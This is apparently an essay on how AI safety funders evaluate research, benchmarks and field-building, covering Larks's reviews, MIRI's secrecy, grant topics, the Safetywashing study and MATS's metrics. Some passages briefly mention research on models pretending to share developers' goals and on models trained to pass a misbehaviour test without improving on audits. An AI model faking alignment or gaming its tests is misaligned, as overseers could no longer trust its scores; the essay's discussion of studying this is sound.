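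Suppose that AI safety work halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one then rises from about 90% to about 95%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the work had this effect should raise that estimate only to about 51% after ten years without a catastrophe. Even if a catastrophe happened, evaluators would learn little from it about which grants had been mistakes.

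A bad proxy is more dangerous in AI safety than in aid, because no final result will correct it. The lack of a final result also weakens the case for relying on judgment. DFID's staff in Liberia could see that the new finance office was failing and, later, that it had recovered. An AI safety grantmaker can see whether a trainee learned to run good experiments or whether an official took an adviser's call, and can become skilled at judging such things. But she gets almost no practice in judging whether those outcomes made a catastrophe less likely. A grantmaker who relies on papers has the same problem.

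## Judging AI safety organisations by what they publish

From 2016 to 2021, a donor who posts on the effective altruism forum as Larks published an annual review of AI safety organisations, based mostly on reading their papers. Larks, who has a background in institutional investing, aimed to "judge the output of each organisation" and compare it with the organisation's budget, roughly as GiveWell does for health charities. In 2018, Larks knew of nobody else attempting this.

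Each of Larks's reviews summarised dozens of papers, usually with a sentence or two of opinion, and listed each organisation's spending and reserves. Larks wrote the final donation choices in a simple cipher so that readers would make up their own minds first.

Larks was open about the method: "We focus on papers, rather than outreach or other activities." One reason was legibility, since papers are much easier to measure. Interest in AI safety had grown a lot, but it was hard to work out who deserved the credit. The other reason was that Larks thought progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work would persuade them better than popular or political campaigns.

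The reviews took a similar position on policy. Larks believed that governments make technical policy in consultation with outside experts, so no useful AI law would pass until leading researchers agreed it was needed. Larks also thought that pushing for regulation too early might turn those researchers against safety, and that outreach to the general public was probably harmful on balance. Larks would have held these views even if lobbying were fully documented, so they aren't legibility bias, though they may be bad political judgment. Still, an adviser who worked quietly with officials would have left almost nothing for the reviews to cover.

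Larks sometimes rated field-building highly on very little evidence. In 2019 Larks called the four-day workshops for computer scientists that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was helping to run very valuable, because a shortage of technically talented recruits was one of the field's main bottlenecks. Larks noted that the workshops had led to hires, but admitted having no first-hand experience of them. In the 2021 review, Larks praised 80,000 Hours' ability to connect people, but gave AI Safety Support, which coached newcomers and planned to spend about $650,000 the next year, one sentence of description and no verdict. A donor using the reviews to choose between charities would have had little reason to pick AI Safety Support.

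Larks wrote in the 2021 review that a non-expert can evaluate a wordy strategy paper much more easily than a technical one, but considered technical papers much more valuable.

Larks also had a good argument for relying on track records. Other funders, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, seemed to look for brilliant individuals to back, and Larks worried that this led them to overfund "skilled rhetoricians" and their own friends. The reviews were bound to favour older organisations, so Larks suggested a division of labour, as in the stock market. People who know a new group well should fund it first, and strangers can take over once it has results they can check. That works for a new research group, which will eventually have papers, but not for a group that runs workshops, which may never become much easier for strangers to judge.

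Larks's method may have added pressure to publish, because it included a reluctance to give to organisations with much more than about 18 months of funding in reserve. A reader replied in 2019 that groups with small reserves have more reason to do whatever will look impressive soon, and that those that refuse to do so are less likely to survive.

By 2021 Larks was relying partly on other people's judgment. In that year's review, Larks reported which group organisations said they would most like to see funded, other than their own. The Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Larks donated to the fund despite its weak public disclosure that year, because what it shared privately was good enough.

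### Why the reviews ended

Larks gave up the reviews because they took too much time, conflicts of interest had piled up, and large donors now funded the field much better (*Larks's Quick takes*, 2022). Larks saw three kinds of organisation left for a small donor to consider. If a large funder already supported an organisation, that funder would probably give less to offset the small donor's gift. If a large funder had rejected the organisation, the small donor was probably wrong to like it. If no large funder had heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either.

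Two people who replied thought the reviews might be more useful than ever, because large funders could read them and change their minds. They seem partly right to me, because an outside opinion of a foundation's grantees is more useful when that foundation supplies most of the money.

No close equivalent has replaced the reviews. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors, but it has little reason to publish them. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, helped with a public comparison of AI safety YouTubers, whose audiences are unusually easy to count. Replacing the reviews is difficult partly because any estimate for the whole field would depend on guesses, and readers would disagree about nearly all of them.

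### MIRI stops publishing

Larks's method became harder to apply to MIRI in November 2018, when executive director Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

One argument for MIRI's policy of working in private was that publishing might help other people build dangerous systems. A commenter on *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum post linking to the announcement, thought that privacy would also help researchers focus. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed the policy as an experiment that would show others what happens when a research group goes quiet.

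Larks found the nondisclosure policy "very awkward to deal with". If donors funded only published results, researchers might release something dangerous to get money, or avoid dangerous topics that somebody needed to study. But a group may also publish nothing because it has found nothing worth publishing, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is doing something wrong. If donors fund every group that says "trust me", they will eventually fund a charlatan.

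In the example of the two thousand proposals, a donor who learned nothing about the projects would rate each at the class average, which is below the funding bar, and fund none. MIRI, however, had years of published work, and a donor who admired that work could reasonably start from a much higher estimate.

She also shouldn't have counted the silence against MIRI, since under the new policy MIRI would be silent whether its results were wonderful or worthless. But this also meant her opinion of MIRI could never improve, and she could learn less each year from the old papers about the staff's current work. In 2019 Larks, who had given to MIRI for many years and called its work groundbreaking, decided not to donate, mainly because of the lack of disclosure and secondarily because of MIRI's large budget. I think this discount was justified, because Larks had no way to tell good secret research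 from bad, and other groups could show what they had done.

MIRI stayed funded after losing Larks's support. It spent $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019, and at the end of 2019 it had enough cash and pledges to cover about 1.4 years at its planned 2020 budget. Other donors evidently trusted its people, or knew more than Larks did. This suggests that some AI safety donors will fund work they can't see, at least when the organisation is already well known. A new group with the same policy would have had much more trouble raising money.

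It is still hard to say whether those donors were right. MIRI reported that its progress in 2019 had been slower than it expected, but Larks gave this modest self-assessment little weight, arguing that organisations differ more in how optimistic they sound than in how well they are doing. MIRI focused mainly on the new research until 2020 and later made policy and communications its priority. The donors who stayed away don't seem to have missed a breakthrough, but most ambitious research fails, so the outcome doesn't prove that the research was a bad bet.

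As a compromise, Larks proposed that major donors read MIRI's secret work and tell smaller donors whether it was worth supporting. This would keep dangerous results private without asking anyone to donate blindly. But it would give a few large funders even more influence, and small donors would have to trust them instead of MIRI.

A group can lose out by not publishing even if it has no formal secrecy policy. At a retreat in early 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models better at working as agents. Its members didn't write up the ideas, which seemed likely to speed up AI, and went back to studying how groups of agents behave. One participant later complained that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and recalled that the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Its funding has since grown. The complaint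 is fair, but it is hard to see what a funder could do about it, since anyone can claim to have withheld a dangerous idea.

### What the largest funder pays researchers to study

The same pressure could affect which alignment problems people work on. In an informal October 2024 count of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants by topic, evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of that year's $28 million total. These are among the most legible outputs in the field, so the figure looks like strong evidence for the critics.

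The evidence from this count of grants is weaker than it looks, because the count was rough and someone else might have sorted the grants differently. Alexander Berger later put technical giving for all of 2024 at $46 million, much more than the count included. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, the true share for evaluations and benchmarks could be anywhere from about 41% (if none of the missing money went to them) to about 80% (if all of it did). The total is also small enough that one call for proposals on a single theme could account for most of it.

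In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months for a much wider range of work. Only one of its 21 research areas was about building benchmarks, and those were for methods of understanding a model's internal workings. A separate call sought better tests of what models can do. Applicants could start with a 300-word summary and expect a reply within two weeks. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million, and some could pay for new organisations.

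Open Philanthropy also admitted in the call that its topics were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and warned readers not to take them for the most important problems. It marked eight areas as favourites, mainly experiments such as trying to make models misbehave or testing whether they pretend to share their developers' goals. It set a high bar for three others: conceptual work on the risks, AI designs that are easier to understand, and entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people.

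That last choice is awkward because Open Philanthropy thought there was an important possibility that no existing approach would be enough for such systems. A high bar might still be a justified discount if most proposals for new plans are bad and the good ones are hard to recognise. But Open Philanthropy didn't explain the bar this way, and some good projects probably go unfunded because its evaluators are unfamiliar with the subject.

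Grant length is a related problem. Open Philanthropy would typically fund a single project for six months to two years, although it acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to become useful. It also offered longer-term support for research organisations. Its interests included theory, and one favourite was the mathematical problem of estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure.

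The growth in technical giving in 2025 doesn't show how the money was divided between topics. The later grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute shows that the same funder will back a mathematician, but it is weak evidence that the funder will fund illegible work, because a Fields medal is an extremely legible credential.

### Looking under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accused most AI safety researchers of choosing problems that are easy to make progress on and neglecting the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better.

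He tells a story about two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. She realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something, though nobody can easily measure whether it has made anyone safer.

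This can happen even if funders are quite forgiving. Suppose 50 researchers work on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Over six months, each researcher has a 5% chance of producing a visible result on the hard problem and an 80% chance on the easy one. A funder renews the grants of everyone with a result and half of those without one. After four six-month grants, about 4 people remain on the hard problem and 33 on the easy one. If the funder had given everyone two years before applying the same rule, about 30 would remain on the hard problem and 50 on the easy one.

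Neither the funder nor the researchers in this example ever preferred the easy problem. But the numbers would be the same if the hard problem were not worth working on. Wentworth accepts that in his model the easy things could be the right ones to work on, and he didn't try to convince anyone who doubted that researchers were neglecting the important problems.

He also had a psychological explanation, that researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn back to something easier almost without noticing. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and blamed student effective altruism clubs for supplying the wrong people. Someone from the training programme MATS replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that around half of those accepted were working professionals.

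Some of the many replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* raised serious objections. One was that researchers can waste just as much time persisting with a hopeless theory. Experts disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be partly wrong. Several research programmes that prominent people were pursuing in 2018 have also made little progress. Another critic pointed out that theorists often cannot tell whether they are getting closer to anything useful. A third thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models.

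Another reply compared the dispute to the early history of language models, when some linguists and computer scientists insisted that neural networks only imitated language and missed its essence, so making them larger was no progress. They turned out to be badly wrong. Wentworth answered that alignment was different because the *most popular* work was poor, not just the average work. But he agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. This was quite a large exception, since interpretability is one of the most popular areas in alignment.

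The best evidence for his view of funding came from a junior researcher in the same comments, who thought that nearly all junior researchers spend too long in a "paper grind". This researcher thought one good paper was worth having because it showed that you could do the work, but the pressure to keep producing after that had made them unhappy. Short grants required visible progress, which had delayed their decision to stop and spend more time learning. In a reply, MATS agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to face a six-month grant deadline and said it wanted to offer some of them one or two years of support. These are only a couple of people's opinions, but they describe the pressure from the inside and are consistent with the arithmetic above.

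Readers still disagreed about the post in a later round of reviews. One gave it −4 points and thought it mostly expressed a taste for physics-style research. Another gave it +4 and found much of it insightful, but thought good alignment research could also come from following one's curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

### Safety scores that rise with everything else

A safety benchmark is useful to a funder only if a better score indicates a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or only how capable a model is. If they measure only capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as safety research.

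They first combined the results of 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single capability score for each model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted mixture of test results that varies most from one model to another. It captured about 71% of the variation between 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and 0% would mean unrelated ones.

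| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. So MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, behaves much like another test of general ability.

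These two benchmarks were fairly likely to correlate with capability, though, because both are meant to measure which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model. Few people who worry about catastrophe would take a high score on either as proof that a model is safe. The models tested also ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise correlations. Among models of similar ability, differences in score might reflect something other than capability. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation also leaves about 60% of the variation in its ranking unexplained by capability.

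Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for many of the other safety benchmarks they tested, but not all, and found it hard to predict which ones would have them. They recommend that anyone who builds a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. This would give funders an easy and useful check, since they could then ask what a benchmark adds. A low correlation wouldn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test can be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing important.

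Benchmarks can also mislead when developers train a model for the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on some of Anthropic's older models. Training a model directly on cases similar to those in one test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this training looked quite different from the test. The paper reports the audit results too, but a funder who saw only the improved test scores could have credited both methods with making the model safer.

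### Other reasons to choose these problems

Researchers may choose experiments because they think experiments work. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trying things, often with crude tricks, and expected alignment to be solved in the same way. He was sceptical of one organisation's attempt to solve it with mathematical proofs, but very excited about its work on evaluations, which he thought belonged to governance and would help to gain time. Somebody who agrees with him would have reason to fund evaluations even without a bias towards legible outputs.

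Urgency also favours quick experiments. If a researcher expects AI to match people at most work within two years, a ten-year theoretical programme looks useless even if it would eventually succeed. But urgency doesn't favour writing papers. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone with these expectations might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that three months at the frontier was like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

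AI safety had already moved away from the academic reward system. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, many researchers publish first on the forum LessWrong or release papers without waiting for peer review. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual conferences and journals: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Unlike Australian universities under the old funding formula, these researchers haven't organised their work around publication counts.

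A forum post is still a legible output, however, at least to other forum members. They can see who wrote it, argue with it, and vote on it. An academic reviewer may find the same post baffling or put little trust in it. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". Leaving academia may therefore have only changed which outputs people count.

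Fashion and concentrated funding could explain some choices better than legibility does. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Safetywashing*, blamed the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that academics had joined in because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." If a few influential people like a topic, researchers will follow them whether or not the topic produces papers that are easy to judge.

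A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff went through research papers looking for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This would push researchers towards work that makes the company look good. It would also mislead outsiders who judged the company's safety research by its papers, since some of the most worrying findings might be missing.

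Salaried researchers at these companies can be roughly compared with people who live on grants. They don't have to apply for renewal every six months, yet they also do a lot of experimental work. Short grants therefore can't be the whole reason experiments are so popular, although the companies' own demands could produce the same pattern. A funder could get better evidence by randomly offering applicants either six months or three years of support. If those with more time moved to problems that take longer to produce results, Wentworth would be right about how grants affect the choice of research, though not necessarily about which problems matter most.

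## Field-building and the multiplier argument

Donors who doubted MIRI could reread its old papers to judge its work. Field-building is harder to judge because its main product is other people's careers, which take years to develop and which several organisations may each claim to have launched. If funders and evaluators favour work with easily visible results, field-building should be at a disadvantage.

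Field-builders run courses, student groups, conferences, shared offices like Constellation in Berkeley, and fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months. Books and blogs also recruit people, but Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, warns in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that most of them never find many readers. In her experience, courses and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, so more people could usefully run one.

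### What the argument assumes

If you persuade a friend as talented as you are to make a career of AI safety research, the field gains a whole second career for a few weeks of your time. Bergal's simplest argument for field-building is that this will usually do more good than spending those weeks on research yourself. People call this the multiplier argument.

The multiplier argument for recruiting a friend works only if the friend is about as able as you are, wouldn't have joined the field anyway, and finds useful work that nobody else would have done. It also requires that the few weeks you'd spend recruiting aren't unusually valuable, so a researcher who is about to finish an important experiment should probably finish it.

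The multiplier can shrink quickly when these conditions are only partly met. Suppose an organiser spends half a year preparing a workshop for 30 people, and six of them later work in AI safety for ten years each. She might claim to have added 60 years of work for half a year of her own. But suppose four of the six would have joined anyway and the workshop only brought them in half a year sooner, the recruits are half as productive as she is, and employers would otherwise have hired people 75% as good as the recruits.

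| Assumption added | Years of work gained | Return on her half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Six people each work for ten years | 60 | 120 to 1 |
| Four would have joined half a year later anyway | 22 | 44 to 1 |
| Recruits are half as productive as the organiser | 11 | 22 to 1 |
| Employers would otherwise have hired people 75% as good | 2.75 | 5.5 to 1 |

A return of 5.5 to 1 is still excellent, but it is less than a twentieth of what the organiser claimed. If the next applicants in line were 95% as good as the recruits, the return would be about 1 to 1, no better than if she had done the research herself. If the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, it would be 22 to 1. The return therefore depends heavily on whether AI safety organisations are short of people or jobs.

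The example also leaves out what the recruits gave up. One commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another agreed that some people shouldn't, but said they knew of two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who were now doing exceptional work on AI risk.

Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at large research and policy organisations could found a field-building organisation or help lead a new one, and would do more good there. She does not extend the multiplier argument to everyone, which would produce a field of people recruiting recruiters. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with research and policy work, and offers her intuitions along with evidence that careers are fairly easy to influence.

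### Asking people what brought them in

That evidence comes mainly from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on long-term risks, such as those from AI, or were interested in doing so. The survey took each of them about three hours. They listed whatever had helped them do more good than similar people of their age, then chose the four most important items. Effective altruism and related ideas accounted for between 45% and 50% of the 867 answers. The rest included "my mom" and a generally altruistic outlook.

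In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose roughly divides credit for the largest influences on these people, giving 40% to organisations, 30% to specific individuals, 15% to written works, and 10% to groups and discussion forums. The individuals had given advice or made introductions, and by this one measure a few of them had as much influence as whole organisations. An outsider would have almost no chance of discovering these contributions without asking the people they helped.

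Among the 34 influences named in the study by Rose's team, the best scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. The team had thought it plausible that a few field-building efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The scoring probably compressed the differences, because a respondent whose whole career depended on one programme could give it no more than the top rating. Still, the result somewhat supports Bergal's view that an ordinary programme can be worth running.

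The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. When asked for their top four influences, 60% named a programme that Bergal's team was funding, although the question didn't mention any programmes. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Another 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, so published work can be very effective field-building too. Only 2% named MATS, but the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when it was new.

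These figures have serious weaknesses, most of which Rose and Bergal point out. The funder chose the respondents. In 2020 its advisers nominated people whose careers they thought promising, and some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. In 2023 some of the names came from field-building organisations. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was running the surveys, and the 2020 responses weren't anonymous to it.

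The choice of respondents makes some findings partly circular. In 2020 the student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got between 40% and 55% of the credit that went to groups of any kind. Those universities may be the best places to recruit, but an adviser with many friends from Oxford will nominate more Oxford graduates, whose answers will then make Oxford's group look influential.

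Both surveys also reached mainly people who had stayed. Rose calls the 2020 data mostly "data about success stories", which reveal little about anyone who joined a student group, disliked it and left for good. Neither survey had a comparison group, so the data can't establish how many respondents would have found the field anyway. In the 2023 survey, 82 people credited a university group. If half of them would have found the field without one, the groups brought in 41 people, and if nine in ten would have, they brought in about 8.

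Bergal also asked nine people who now do work she admires how they got there. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient, thought friends at Oxford had made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Marius Hobbhahn described a much larger effect, saying of his organisation, "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the stories.

The career of Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind, shows how easily several programmes can claim credit for the same person. His influences include a Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer camp, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships and a mentor at Anthropic. He nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street instead. If each of these influences was necessary, each organisation could truthfully say that he wouldn't be in the field without it. A funder who added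 up their claims would count him many times.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to anybody in effective altruism and had roughly ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey, whose respondents the funder had chosen. Asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 38.7% named personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% effective altruism groups. Personal contacts were also the most common negative influence on people's involvement, at 13.2%. The results for 80,000 Hours and groups make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy's selection alone produced their high scores in its survey, but the *EA Survey* also reached only people who had stayed in effective altruism.

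The surveys are good evidence that these programmes played a part in many careers, but they do not reliably show how many of those careers would not have happened otherwise. A fair evaluator would therefore heavily discount a field-builder's own count of successes. Research grants deserve some discount too, since another team might have published the same result a few months later.

### What MATS counts

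MATS reports its results largely as counts of papers and citations. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it advertised 446 past fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. By August, it was advertising more than 630 researchers, 215 papers and 17,000 citations.

The h-index and citation count are odd measures of a training programme, because both can keep rising for years after the programme stops training people. Citations more than doubled between the two announcements, while the number of researchers rose by about 40%.

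Both announcements were advertisements to people who want to do research and who reasonably care whether they will publish, so the paper counts in them don't demonstrate pressure from funders. MATS also reports where its alumni end up. Its call for autumn 2026 gave the share who work in AI safety and the share who had co-founded active AI safety startups (10%).

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS also asked fellows to rate their own progress. They reported an average gain of 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. Mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. These are judgements about people rather than counts of output, but the ability mentors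 credited most often was still writing a good paper.

The paper count probably exaggerates what MATS itself contributed. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, 10% of respondents thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought it had made their publication much better. MATS may also have helped its fellows in ways these questions didn't cover.

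An unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, which had 123 respondents, lists what people thought they had gained. Greater research or technical skill came up 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. A fellowship can therefore make a newcomer more legible to employers as well as more skilled. Legibility is very useful to the newcomer, but the field gains less if her résumé only moves her ahead of an equally good applicant for the same job. The field does gain something if employers had been overlooking her ability. The analysis treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

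MATS is unusually well placed to get better evidence. According to MATS (2026), another unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS made around 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so some people on the waiting list are probably as good as some who got in. Comparing the two groups after a few years would give much better evidence of MATS's effect than 17,000 citations do.

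### Is the shortage one of money or of status?

Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since 2022, argued in 2025 that the AI safety field systematically undervalues founders and field-builders compared with researchers and prolific writers. Applications to MATS were growing by 120% a year from would-be mentors and 80% from would-be fellows, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would require annual growth of 33% to 78%. At 25% a year, it would become only about six times larger in that time.

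Kidd blames the incentives, saying that researchers tend to get higher status, better pay and easier access to the offices where influential people work. Founders who become well known in AI safety mostly work in research-heavy roles, and he complains that 80,000 Hours' podcast rarely features any other kind. He also thinks the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are often poorly suited to starting organisations. Kidd declares a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder himself, and describes the post as "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked.

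His growth figures show that many people want to enter the field and few get in, but they don't show why. Low status for field-builders would produce that pattern, but so would a surge of weak applications as AI became famous, or a shortage of jobs for people who finish the training.

A shortage of money doesn't explain this well, at least for the largest funder. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about as much as the $157 million that Berger reported for technical AI safety. It has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers. The comparison isn't exact because the team also covers other global catastrophic risks, but by then it worked mostly on AI. Bergal moved to the team full-time because she had come to think its grants did several times as much good as technical ones, though she now sees better technical opportunities than she did in 2021.

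Coefficient assigns a third of its AI grantmakers and nine-figure sums to field-building, which is strong evidence against the charge that funders undervalue the work because it doesn't produce papers. Bergal wrote her post because people in AI safety seemed much less eager to do this work than Coefficient was to fund it.

Others agree that people are scarcer than money. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the page for a new fellowship track, describes a field with more promising ideas than "general managers" to carry them out, and more funding than organisations can use. Coefficient Giving likewise reports more promising projects than people, and has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. But all of these statements come from organisations that were trying to recruit.

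In a similar appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of Coefficient's staff wrote that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned. Readers were sceptical. One commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, complained that organisations plead for people, attract thousands of very smart applicants and then reject them. He also named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including two field-builders, MATS and the journalism programme Tarbell. The staff member replied that good organisations can still lack money because they want a variety of funders, fall below Coefficient's bar for extra spending, or are waiting for somebody to investigate them. So some field-builders do need money, but the same explanations apply to the other three organisations, which do research or evaluations.

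The field therefore seems to lack people whom funders and employers already trust to run something. This affects the multiplier, because a workshop that produces one good manager may open up jobs for ten researchers, while one that produces ten more junior applicants may mostly increase competition for existing jobs.

Status could help explain why so few experienced people come forward. Hazell, writing about grantmaking, noted that research has a "built-in status mechanism", because a researcher produces something that others can evaluate and credit her for. Grantmakers have no public artefact to show their peers. Field-builders are in a similar position, though a successful fellowship at least has a name and famous alumni. If this is right, the bias toward legible outputs affects who chooses to do this work more than who funds it.

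Nobody has measured this, and there are other explanations. One commenter on Bergal's post thought people avoided field-building because "it's not a real career" and they feared being unable to return if a new organisation failed. The commenter proposed that Coefficient insure selected founders by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person, and most would probably find work well before the five years were up. If the offer brought in many more founders, that would suggest fear of failure was a large part of the problem. Pay could also matter, since even a large funder's grantees may pay less than AI companies do.

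Some researchers share Bergal's view, which suggests that not all of them look down on field-building. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research lab Redwood, called the work "underdone and underrated" and wanted people to combine it with research. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought MATS was at the very least competitive with his own lab as a way to get more safety research done, but he didn't know how many of the people Bergal wanted to redirect could found anything. Bergal chose whom to quote, and Coefficient funds Redwood, so their support is weaker evidence than support from strangers would be.

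### Dilution, harm and automation

Funders may also have had other reasons to grow the field slowly. According to Kidd, grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, and an influential 2022 memo argued that a mass movement would lower the field's quality. That worry is about who would join, so a funder could hold it even if every effect of a workshop were visible.

Kidd replies that later stages can filter people out and that total output can rise even as the average falls. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each produce 10 units of useful work a year, and another 1,000 join who each produce 4. The average drops to 7, but the total rises from 10,000 to 14,000. The field would be worse off only if the newcomers reduced the original researchers' output by more than 40%, through demands on their time or damage to the field's reputation. This seems unlikely for a selective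 fellowship, but less so for a mass movement whose members speak for the field in public.

MATS's own ratings show no sign of decline so far. In each of four successive cohorts, mentors rated fellows between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 on average. But mentors may unconsciously grade fellows relative to others in their cohort, which would hide a gradual decline.

Worse, recruits may do harm. Bergal mentions people who misrepresent the field's ideas, put off potential allies or gain power and misuse it, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency billionaire who had been a major donor. Recruits may also end up making AI more powerful. In an early survey, 78% of MATS alumni were working on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities, but in a later comment MATS put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at only 8 to 1. At that ratio, the programme does net good unless the average capabilities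 researcher does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good.

Averages can be misleading here, because one founder may matter more than hundreds of employees. A commenter pointed out that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in catastrophic risk. If field-building is blamed for those companies, its record so far could be strongly negative. Bergal and others answer that it should then also be credited with the whole movement concerned about these risks, without which the world would be less aware of them. That dispute is very hard to settle. Bergal's other answer, that AI attracts so much money and talent that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up, is more useful to a funder deciding now.

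Automation may be the most serious objection. One commenter guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. In the workshop example, the return falls from 5.5 to 2 if each recruit has three useful years instead of ten. If AI takes over the work in two years and training takes one of them, the return is 1, and the organiser gains nothing by recruiting.

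Other commenters replied that new people add much of their value outside research, in policy, communication and helping others understand what is happening. Recruits to those jobs may stay useful for longer. Bergal added that people often begin useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. She conceded that the objection had some merit for programmes aimed at school pupils, although one person in the discussion had seen even school pupils contribute within a year.

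## Policy work that depends on relationships

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later his group met with a member of Congress who didn't know how hard it is to tell what is going on inside a large language model. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked him for something explaining what a data center is.

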